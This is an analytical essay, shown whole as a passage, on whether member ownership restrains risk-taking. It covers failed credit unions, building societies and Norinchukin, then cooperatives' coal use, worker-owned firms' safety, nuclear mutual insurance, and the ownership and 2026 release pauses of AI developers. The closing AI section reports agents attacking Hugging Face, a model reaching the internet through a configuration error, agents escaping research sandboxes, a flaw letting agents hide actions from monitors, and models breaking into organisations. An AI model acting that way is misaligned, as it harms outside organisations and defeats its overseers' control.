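Borrowers suffered too, although they were members. A New York Times investigation in 2019 found that lenders, including credit unions, had given drivers loans they had little chance of repaying from fares. Many of the loans required only interest payments, on the assumption that the medallion would rise in value and the borrower could refinance. By then, more than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy. In 2020 the regulator sold most of the failed lenders' taxi loans to an investment firm, Marblegate, which agreed the next year to cut many drivers' debts to $170,000, with a guarantee from the city.

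This is strong evidence against relying on a credit union's concern for its borrowers, which Li and van Rijn give as a reason for its caution. While medallion prices rose, the loans seemed to serve members very well. An owner-driver could borrow against a medallion to pay for a house, and a credit union that refused would have seemed to be failing its members. Because members, managers and directors all depended on the same trade, few had reason to question whether prices would last.

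### The Dunfermline Building Society

The Dunfermline, owned by its savers and mortgage borrowers, was Scotland's largest building society, with about £3.3 billion in assets. During the 2000s, it moved beyond ordinary home loans. When it failed in March 2009, it had about £650 million in commercial property loans, many made near the top of the market. It had also bought about £150 million of mortgages from GMAC and Lehman Brothers and spent heavily on a computer system that lost much of its value.

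British law required a building society to keep at least three-quarters of its lending in loans secured on homes. The Dunfermline's commercial loans came to about a fifth of its assets, so its ruinous move into a new business did not break the rule. A loss of 15 percent on those loans would cost about £100 million, far more than a society with annual profits of a few million pounds could replace.

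The government considered putting in capital but decided the society could never afford to repay it. The society's chairman disagreed and said a smaller sum would have been enough. As a mutual, the society had no shares to sell, so the argument was about how much it could repay out of its profits.

Nationwide took over the Dunfermline's savings, branches and better home loans, and no saver lost money. The Treasury paid Nationwide about £1.6 billion to match the savings it took on. The Treasury expected to recover most of this from the commercial loans and other assets left behind. The deposit insurance scheme, which other banks and societies fund, would contribute to the shortfall.

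### The Co-operative Bank and Britannia

The Co-operative Bank was a company owned by the Co-operative Group, a consumer cooperative with millions of members, most of whom had joined through its food shops. Depositing money at the bank did not make someone an owner. In August 2009 the bank merged with Britannia, the second-largest building society, which roughly tripled the bank's size. Britannia had been owned by its savers and borrowers, so the loans it brought to the merger came from a true mutual.

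Britannia had lent heavily on commercial property and to homebuyers who could not get ordinary mortgages, and some of those loans were bad. In June 2013, regulators announced that the bank needed another £1.5 billion of capital. The Group and the bank asked Sir Christopher Kelly, a former senior civil servant, to investigate. He reported in 2014 that the merger was a main cause of the shortfall and that the bank had not examined Britannia's property loans closely enough beforehand. He also blamed an abandoned computer project, compensation for mis-sold insurance and poor management after the merger. Neville Richardson, who had run Britannia and then the merged bank, denied that Britannia had brought the bank down and pointed to decisions made after he left in 2011.

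The Group's members had a formal say in how it was run. They elected area committees, from which directors rose through regional boards to the Group's own board. Lord Myners, a former Treasury minister who reviewed the system in 2014, concluded that it produced directors without the skills to oversee such a complex business. Paul Flowers, the bank's chairman from 2010 to 2013, was a Methodist minister with little banking experience. He told a parliamentary committee that the bank had about £3 billion in assets, when it had about £47 billion. While he was chairman, the bank tried to buy more than 600 branches from Lloyds, and it did not drop the plan until April 2013.

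Bondholders rather than taxpayers rescued the bank. The bondholders, including several thousand small investors, had to exchange their bonds for shares or new debt, and the Group's stake fell from 100 percent to 30 percent. The Group lost £2.5 billion in 2013 and sold its farms and pharmacies. Investment funds then controlled the bank for about a decade, until Coventry Building Society bought it for £780 million in January 2025. The purchase returned the bank to mutual ownership, though Coventry's members did not get a vote on it.

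### Norinchukin's foreign bonds

Norinchukin Bank is the central institution of Japan's farming, fishing and forestry cooperatives. Farm households save more with their local cooperatives than they borrow, and the surplus passes up through regional federations to Norinchukin, which invests it. Many local cooperatives lose money on their farming services and depend on banking income to cover the losses, so they need Norinchukin to pay them a steady return. Interest rates in Japan were close to zero for most of two decades, so the bank looked for that return abroad.

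Norinchukin bought tens of trillions of yen of American and European government bonds and other securities, largely with short-term loans in foreign currency. This was profitable as long as short-term rates stayed below the yield on the bonds. When central banks raised rates from 2022, the profit turned into a loss. An owner who borrows at 5 percent to hold a bond paying 2 percent loses $3 a year on every $100 invested. American credit unions had similar bonds in 2023, but they could keep holding them because their depositors, unlike Norinchukin's lenders, accepted low rates.

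In 2024 the bank decided to sell at least ¥10 trillion of low-yielding bonds and accept the losses. It lost about ¥1.8 trillion, or $12 billion, in the year to March 2025. Its member cooperatives paid for this by providing well over ¥1 trillion of new capital. The chief executive resigned, and the bank forecast a return to profit for the following year.

Norinchukin had already lost more than ¥500 billion in the year to March 2009, mainly on securities linked to the American credit crisis, and had raised ¥1.9 trillion from its members. The second loss came from a different risk, since most of the bonds were sound and the problem was their fixed interest rates. Both times, the bank was under pressure to invest elsewhere because it had far more of its members' money than Japanese farmers wanted to borrow. After the second loss, a panel set up by Japan's agriculture ministry recommended appointing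 board members with investment expertise from outside the cooperatives.

### What the cases have in common

| | Members and decisions | Main bet | Board | Pressure to earn more on spare funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Central | Three elections apart | Private mortgage bonds, up to ten times capital | Trusted ratings | Strong |
| WesCorp | Two elections apart | Private mortgage bonds, almost 11 times capital | Heard little about losses | Strong |
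| Taxi lenders | One election apart | Medallions, 71 percent of loans at Melrose | Ignored examiners | Weak |
| Dunfermline | One election apart | Commercial property, a fifth of assets | New to this lending | Moderate |
| Co-operative Bank | Several elections apart | Britannia's property loans | Little banking experience | Weak |
| Norinchukin | Several tiers apart | Foreign bonds | Few outside investment experts | Strong |

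The most consistent feature is concentration, since all eight firms held enough of one kind of asset that a single market could seriously damage them. The size of a bet relative to capital matters more than its share of assets, and members would have had trouble working out either figure from a rate sheet or an annual meeting.

Distance from members made oversight harder at the central institutions and at the Co-operative Bank. But the taxi lenders show that being close to members doesn't ensure good oversight. Their members knew the taxi trade better than any regulator, but they had borrowed against the same medallion prices as everyone else. An outsider with no stake in medallions would have been more likely to ask what would happen if the price fell.

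A more expert board might have stopped the Britannia merger, which went ahead only because loans were not examined. Expertise may not have been enough in the other cases. Norinchukin employed professional investors and had decades of experience in foreign markets. U.S. Central had a credit department and a trading desk, but it misjudged mortgage bonds, as did much of Wall Street.

A central institution's role puts it under pressure to earn a return. Its members deposit the most money when they have few good loans to make, which is often when safe investments pay little. The institution then has to accept a low return, turn deposits away or take more risk. Members who can move their money will notice a low return long before they notice the risk. A local mutual that mainly lends its members' savings to other members faces less of this pressure, so the central institutions' record is not a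 reliable guide to every member-owned firm.

These failures show that member ownership does not always prevent large gambles. They can't show how often it fails to, because this section includes only firms that lost. Member-owned firms that survived may have had equally weak boards that nobody investigated. Many shareholder-owned firms, such as Lehman Brothers and Royal Bank of Scotland, made bets at least as large.

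The corporates are the only one of these cases where the failures can be compared with a full count of institutions. Five of the 28 institutions in the upper two tiers failed, or 18 percent, compared with about 1 percent of local credit unions over the same three and a half years. Even that rate is hard to generalise from, because the five failures were not independent. The corporates had money in U.S. Central as well as in similar bonds, so one collapse in the mortgage market hit them all. GAO found that the corporates that failed had invested substantially more in private mortgage securities than those that survived, although credit unions owned both groups.

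## Harm to people who are not members

The failures of the corporates, the taxi lenders and the others mostly hurt people and firms that dealt with them. Finance offers little evidence on how member-owned firms treat outsiders, because its measures of risk cover only the firm's own solvency. Power companies and sawmills offer a little more, but few studies compare firms that differ only in who owns them.

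### Electric cooperatives and coal

A coal-fired power station harms people downwind whether or not they buy its electricity, and its carbon dioxide affects the whole world. In much of rural America, customers own their electricity supplier as a cooperative. Private companies saw too little profit in serving thinly populated areas, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an advocacy group. Most other Americans buy power from investor-owned utilities. If member ownership made firms careful about harming outsiders, cooperatives should rely less on coal than investor-owned utilities in similar circumstances.

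Electric cooperatives rely on coal more than the country as a whole does. The table gives percentages of the electricity supply in 2024, mostly from *Only Minor Shifts Were Seen in the 2024 Electric Cooperative Fuel Mix* (2026) by NRECA, the cooperatives' trade association.

| | Electric cooperatives | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 23.3 | 15.1 |
| Natural gas | about 36 | 43.3 |
| Nuclear | 15.4 | 18.1 |
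| Wind, solar and other renewables except hydropower | nearly 15 | about 17 |

The cooperatives' gas figure comes from NRECA (2025) and is for 2023, but it hardly changed in 2024. The national column covers all power stations, including those that cooperatives own. Cooperatives sell roughly an eighth of the country's electricity, so without them the national coal share would be about 14 percent. That share would still include city-owned utilities, federal dams and independent power companies, so it is not the figure for investor-owned utilities.

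Cooperatives cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 22 percent between 2005 and 2024, according to a fact sheet from NRECA, while the American power sector as a whole cut emissions by roughly 40 percent. Growth may explain part of the difference, since cooperatives' sales grew faster than national sales in both 2023 and 2024. Cooperatives made much larger cuts in sulphur dioxide (87 percent) and nitrogen oxides (74 percent), which do more of their harm close to the power station. Federal law limits both gases, so the larger cuts may not mean that members care more about pollution they breathe themselves. NRDC's *Power Sector Emissions Rise as Gas Replaces Coal* reports that the whole sector has cut sulphur dioxide by 96 percent and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent since 1990. The starting years differ, so these figures can't show whether cooperatives or the whole sector did better.

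Several things besides ownership could explain the extra coal, including geography. Church and Comstock, of the U.S. Energy Information Administration, report that nearly all the coal capacity in two grid regions covering much of the middle of the country opened before 1990, so an investor-owned utility there would also have inherited old coal plants.

Federal policy also favoured coal while many cooperatives were building power stations with government loans and guarantees. A 1978 law barred most new power stations from using oil or natural gas as their main fuel until Congress repealed it in 1987. The ban also applied to investor-owned utilities, but it mattered most to the utilities that were building power stations. Later, cooperatives could not directly claim the main federal tax credits for wind and solar power, because they generally pay no income tax. Congress changed that in 2022,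 and NRECA expects new federal grants and loans to further increase cooperatives' renewable supply.

Old contracts slow any change in how local electric cooperatives get their power. Nearly eight in ten belong to a larger cooperative that generates or buys power for them, usually under a decades-long contract. Kit Carson, a cooperative in New Mexico, paid $37 million in 2016 to leave its supplier. According to an article on Newsio (2021), cooperatives had lagged other utilities in closing coal plants, although announcements at the time suggested that they might be catching up.

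These explanations don't excuse every coal plant. *Illinois rural co-ops still tied to major polluter* (Ruiz-Branch, 2025) reports that most of the state's 25 or so rural cooperatives still use the Prairie State coal plant, and many own a share of it. Prairie State opened in 2012, long after the restrictions on gas had ended, so the cooperatives that invested in it chose coal. They must keep repaying what they borrowed even if they stop using the plant.

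Members can have good reason to keep a polluting plant open. Suppose an old coal plant saves a cooperative's members $10 million a year compared with cleaner power, and its smoke does $30 million of harm. If members suffer a tenth of that harm, or $3 million, they are $7 million better off with the plant open, but everyone together is $20 million worse off. Self-interested members would close the plant if they suffered more than a third of the harm, which is possible with soot but not with carbon dioxide. According to NRECA's fact sheet, cooperatives base every decision on affordability and reliability, and a quarter of the households they serve have incomes below $35,000.

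Shareholders have even less reason to count the harm, since few of them live near the plant. The Center for Progressive Reform (2025) argues that investor ownership discourages spending on clean energy and calls progress at investor-owned utilities lackluster. *US power sector pushes back against climate regulations* (Melvin, 2025) reports that large utilities and cooperatives have both lobbied to repeal emissions standards for power stations, arguing that the stations' emissions are negligible on a global scale.

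The national figures are evidence against the idea that cooperative ownership reliably prevents pollution, but they don't show that it causes pollution. A better test would compare cooperatives with investor-owned utilities in the same states, with similar contracts and plants of similar age.

### Injuries in worker-owned firms

Workers own some firms, just as customers own rural electric cooperatives. The people at risk from a saw or a hot press in these firms are the owners themselves, so workplace safety is an easier test than pollution of whether owners prevent harm. If owners don't protect themselves, there is less reason to expect them to protect strangers.

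Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg (1996), in *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety*, compared the answers of 1,285 workers in the wood products industry of the Pacific Northwest. Some worked in cooperatives and others in firms with an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), which holds company shares on employees' behalf. The rest worked in conventional firms, with or without a union. The cooperatives and ESOP firms did no better than the conventional ones on various measures of safety, and did worse on some.

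Grunberg and colleagues suggest that the employee-owned firms' precarious finances were part of the reason. Workers who own a struggling mill may put off replacing a dangerous machine or keep working when they are tired, because slowing production could cost them their wages and savings. Similarly, the manager of a mutual close to failure may take risks that a secure manager would refuse. The firms' finances also make it hard to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of financial trouble in this study.

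Injury figures are hard to compare because firms report injuries differently. Grunberg (1986), in *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production*, studied ten plywood cooperatives and four conventional firms. The cooperatives had worse accident records, but he concluded that they over-reported accidents while conventional firms under-reported them. Suppose 10 of every 100 workers are hurt each year at both a conventional mill and a cooperative. If the conventional mill records 6 injuries per 100 workers and the cooperative records 11, the cooperative looks almost twice as dangerous. Workers who are also owners are presumably less afraid of annoying a boss by reporting an injury.

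The 1996 study partly avoids this problem because workers described their own injuries and conditions, so the answers did not depend on what the mill recorded. The employee-owned firms still showed no advantage. However, workers in different firms may judge danger differently. For example, a worker-owner who expects a safe mill may complain more about an unsafe one.

The plywood cooperatives also used hired workers, who faced the mills' dangers but were not owners. Grunberg attributes the cooperatives' lower productivity to behaviour that developed where they relied heavily on hired labour. Comparing injuries among owners and hired workers doing the same jobs would show more directly whether owners protect hired workers as well as themselves.

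*Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety* (Kardas, 1997) is a reply to Grunberg and colleagues that presents findings from Washington state and Canada. Kardas warned against assuming that employees who own shares also have much say in how the firm operates. An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) can leave managers in full control, so a poor safety record at an ESOP firm does not necessarily mean that workers with real authority would have accepted the same risks.

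More recent evidence is more favourable to employee ownership. Palis and Kruse (2024), in *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time*, matched pension filings to injury records that employers sent to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, from 2016 to 2019. They used the standard injury rate:

rate = injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked

One hundred full-time employees work 200,000 hours in a year, so the rate is the number of incidents per 100 full-time employees a year. A site with 50 full-time employees and two injuries has a rate of 4. The average in the study was 4.87. After adjusting for industry, size, unions and other differences, Palis and Kruse estimated that sites with an ESOP had 0.44 to 0.66 fewer incidents per 100 workers, a reduction of 9 to 13 percent.

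Many of these sites were not worker-owned in the ordinary sense. Walmart, Target, Costco, Lowe's and Publix together accounted for 44 percent of the ESOP sites. Publix, a supermarket chain, is largely employee-owned. At the other four, employees may hold shares through the plan, but other investors hold most of the stock and the employees don't control the company. The result could therefore reflect the benefits of a small financial stake, or the way a few big retailers run their stores.

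Palis and Kruse also followed 374 companies that adopted an ESOP during the period, and found a significant fall in injuries in the second year afterwards. This is better evidence than a comparison of different firms, but the data cover four years, so only companies that adopted a plan in 2017 had figures for both the year before and the second year after. Employers supplied the injury counts, and if workers with shares felt pressure to keep the official count low, recorded injuries would fall even if real ones did not. The brief describes its evidence as preliminary, and *Employee Ownership and ESOPs* (2025), a research summary from Rutgers University, repeats its main finding.

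Studies of firms that become fully worker-owned could provide better evidence on injuries. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2025) compares Italian firms whose workers bought a majority stake with similar firms that stayed in conventional ownership. The paper covers wages, employment and productivity, but the same method could work for injuries, especially serious ones that a firm can't easily leave out of its records.

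### How nuclear operators share losses

American nuclear operators use a different arrangement, in which separately owned firms pay for each other's accidents. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Many of the operators are investor-owned utilities, so their record isn't evidence of how a customer-owned plant would be run.

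NEIL covers damage to the plants themselves. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must have at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up after an accident, and only NEIL sells it. Bernews' *AM Best Revises Nuclear Electric’s Outlooks* (2026) reports that NEIL aims to hold enough money for two of the largest losses it covers. If it runs short, it can stop paying dividends and charge each member up to ten times that member's annual premium. A member that pays $2 million a year could owe another $20 million because of another member's accident. NEIL has never had to make this charge.

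A separate system covers harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site has $500 million of liability cover from a pool of ordinary insurers. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator must pay up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, whichever plant had the accident. The maximum for all 95 reactors is about $15 billion. The law would require operators to share this cost even if they had no mutual.

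Suppose carelessness at one reactor adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident large enough to trigger the full charge. The expected cost to every other reactor is $158,000 a year. That may be too little to justify one owner spending much on checking a competitor, but the total across the other 94 reactors is nearly $15 million a year. Each owner would still prefer the others to pay for the checking, so INPO charges all of them. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, just under $1 million per reactor.

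Sharing losses can also make a plant's operator less careful, because others pay part of the cost of its mistakes. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. NEIL's efforts include employing engineers who work with its members. NEIL also requires members to join INPO, as Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*.

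INPO sends about 20 people to each site roughly every two years, some of them permanent inspectors and others on loan from other operators. It gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5, where 1 is the best, and announces every grade to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others. The grade also affects what the plant pays NEIL for insurance.

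The strongest example of INPO's influence is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors reported serious problems from 1984, including employees asleep at work. The federal regulator shut the plant in 1987. INPO took the warnings that the company had ignored to the company's board and the regulator, and an industry panel condemned the company's plan for reopening. Several senior executives lost their jobs. The industry's inspectors were able to act against a member, but their criticism was effective largely because the regulator could keep the plant closed.

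Outsiders benefit from this partly because a nuclear accident is expensive for the operator. The insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion. An operator that wanted only to avoid the clean-up would still have had a strong reason to prevent the accident. A coal plant, by contrast, can harm its neighbours with smoke every day without damaging itself.

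American nuclear plants became safer on several measures after 1979. In 2010, INPO's president told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that reactors used to shut down automatically about seven times a year on average, and that the average had fallen to zero. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* also reports his claim that routine radiation exposure among plant workers had fallen to a sixth of its former level. Both figures came from INPO, which wanted credit for the improvement, and neither directly measures harm to the public.

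They also lack a comparison group, because every American operator joined INPO. The government tightened its own rules and enforcement after Three Mile Island, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes. Operators also gained experience with their reactors and could make more money by avoiding shutdowns. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, gives INPO much of the credit. Interviews can show how the pressure worked, but not how much of the improvement would have happened without it. NEIL's effect is even harder to isolate, because the shared liability, the inspections and the threat of government action all operated together.

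The inspections have also missed serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had developed over years while INPO and federal inspectors were visiting the plant.

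## How AI developers are owned and how they have made release decisions

Users do not own OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, four of the leading American AI developers. Investors and staff hold most of the residual claim on each company, but ordinary shareholders have little control because a foundation, a trust or a few founders can outvote them.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who holds the shares | Listed on a stock market |
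|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft about 27%, the Foundation about 26%, staff and other investors about 47% (October 2025) | No |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders can decide the rest | Amazon about 15%, Alphabet about 14%, the rest founders, staff and other investors | November 2026 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Two founders with roughly half the votes | Mostly outside investors | 2004 |
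| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Mostly outside investors | 2012 |

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

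The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, including outsiders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a very large listed company they need shares worth at least $2 million to do so.

The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, confirms that the Foundation must approve safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but it is not the only body that can remove them.

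This veto has limited independence because most of the people who could overrule the company's directors on a release are those directors themselves. The Foundation and the company have almost the same board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who heads the Safety and Security Committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general to keep him off the company's board.

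After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $135 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Staff and other investors held about 47 percent, and the Foundation held about 26 percent. OpenAI has raised more money since, so these shares will have changed.

The restructuring also removed a limit on investors' profits. Before, the nonprofit would have received any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake, so someone who invested $10 million could have made at most about $1 billion. Shareholders can now gain more from an enormous success without risking a larger loss. This gives them more reason to gamble, but only if they think they might have reached the old limit.

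Foundations also control some of the European savings banks that scored almost as well as cooperatives in Hesse and Čihák's comparison. This result is mildly encouraging about foundation control, but only with respect to a firm's own solvency.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and new shareholders

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting staff options and other shares it may still have to issue.

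Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before the listing, divides its shares into five classes:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each.
- Class N shares, mostly for business partners such as Amazon and Google, have no votes except where the law requires them.
- Class T gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors.
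- Class F is a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Class E gives the rest of the staff votes on a few limited matters.

Only Class A and Class N carry a right to profits. Classes T, F and E exist purely for control.

The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. One is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January. The trustees choose their successors, as the trustees of the old mutual savings banks did, but those banks, unlike Anthropic, had no shareholders.

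Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

The original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent, and the majority required grows over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and staff can now overrule the trust if they act together. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. This is one person's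 opinion, but it is a reason not to assume that the trust's majority on the board guarantees caution.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four control it (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. The Class F and Class E shares then disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its board majority, and the founders would no longer have a controlling vote.

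Anthropic's founders each kept between 237 million and 241 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each also sold shares worth about $280 million. In Rasmusen's theory, a mutual's managers are cautious because they would gain nothing from a successful gamble. Anthropic's managers would gain enormously from success, so any caution they show needs a different explanation, such as their beliefs about the technology or how much they could lose.

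Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, although they also sell AI that competes with it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Before the offering, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* estimated that Amazon owned 14.7 percent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned 13.7 percent. Their Class N shares give them almost no votes, but the two companies supply much of the computing power Anthropic needs. Anthropic planned to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it used them.

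### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, which develops its own AI, has had public shareholders since 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each, which have long given them about half of all votes.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg also holds Meta shares with extra votes. Webull, a share-trading platform, puts his voting power at about 60 percent. Elon Musk has considerable voting power at SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and listed its shares in June 2026. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's share classes in the same tradition.

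Unlike a listed bank's managers, these founders don't risk a takeover if they give up profit. Shareholders couldn't remove Zuckerberg if he delayed a model for a year, or if he released one that most of them thought too dangerous.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after an incident. In July, its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

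In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. While training was stopped, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

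The exercise also helped outsiders. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. An attacker could have exploited the flaw to run code on those websites' systems. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's own systems were safe when training resumed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

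Neither newspaper's account of the September pause mentions the Foundation, so the pause is better evidence of how OpenAI's managers respond to a frightening incident than of how foundation control affects their decisions.

OpenAI made a more direct release decision than a training pause when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. This is the best example of caution among these cases, because OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results. It did not abandon the product line, and about a month later thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2.

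In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It had not paused anything before then. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In the summer, Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month before that post, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The company stopped some work without having pledged to, so the pledge is a poor guide to what it did.

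Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he also implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model at the end of September but restricted access to it, and about a month later thezvi described it as still under evaluation. Restricted access may reflect caution, but a company short of computing power would also limit its first users.

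These cases disprove the claim that investor-funded developers will never hold anything back. They are much weaker evidence of how often such developers hold back when they should, because pauses and delays attract attention, while internal objections to a release that went ahead may never become public. The pauses with known lengths were also short. OpenAI's second pause lasted a week and a half, whereas Amodei argued in an essay on September 12 that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk (Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

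The cases also cannot show whether the developers were protecting outsiders or themselves. An agent that breaks into another company's computers harms an outsider, but it also exposes its developer to lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even a company concerned only with its own survival would have had good reason to pause after that.

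### Promises after the listing

Amodei renewed his commitment to caution on the day Anthropic listed its shares, promising to take as long as necessary to train and release models. He said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose.

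thezvi reads the prospectus less generously. In his view, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. That fits the policy it adopted in February better than it fits Amodei's promise.

Anthropic now has more money to cover a delay, but also more bills to pay. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. At the end of September, before the listing, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what falls due within a year. It could also keep selling its existing models while it delayed a new one. It could afford to miss a release date by several months, but commitments of this size would make a delay of several years much harder.

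Anthropic's owners would not bear the full cost of a disaster. The company told investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. If an incident did $5 trillion of harm, shareholders could lose their entire stake, about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, but the other $3.5 trillion would fall on the victims or on governments. Outsiders have no vote in the company, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways they can put pressure on it. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

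### What staff have wanted

Staff are one group that could own an AI developer as its members, and they have twice expressed their views in large numbers. The first time was in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

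The dispute wasn't openly about whether to release a particular model, although Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, complained in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The letter therefore doesn't show that staff wanted faster releases, but staff did side with the chief executive against a board whose job was to put the nonprofit's mission before profit.

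OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. The company was arranging a sale of their shares that valued it at about $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have ended the sale. Loyalty to Altman or fear that the company would collapse could also have led them to sign the letter, and there is no good way to separate these motives. The employees did not need votes to win because the board, despite having full legal control, could not run OpenAI without them.

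In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is evidence that many staff worry about the speed of development, including people likely to profit from it. But even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a fifth of the staff it had by September. Signing was also a weaker test of caution than accepting a delay at one's own company, because no developer loses customers to a rival if all of them slow down together.

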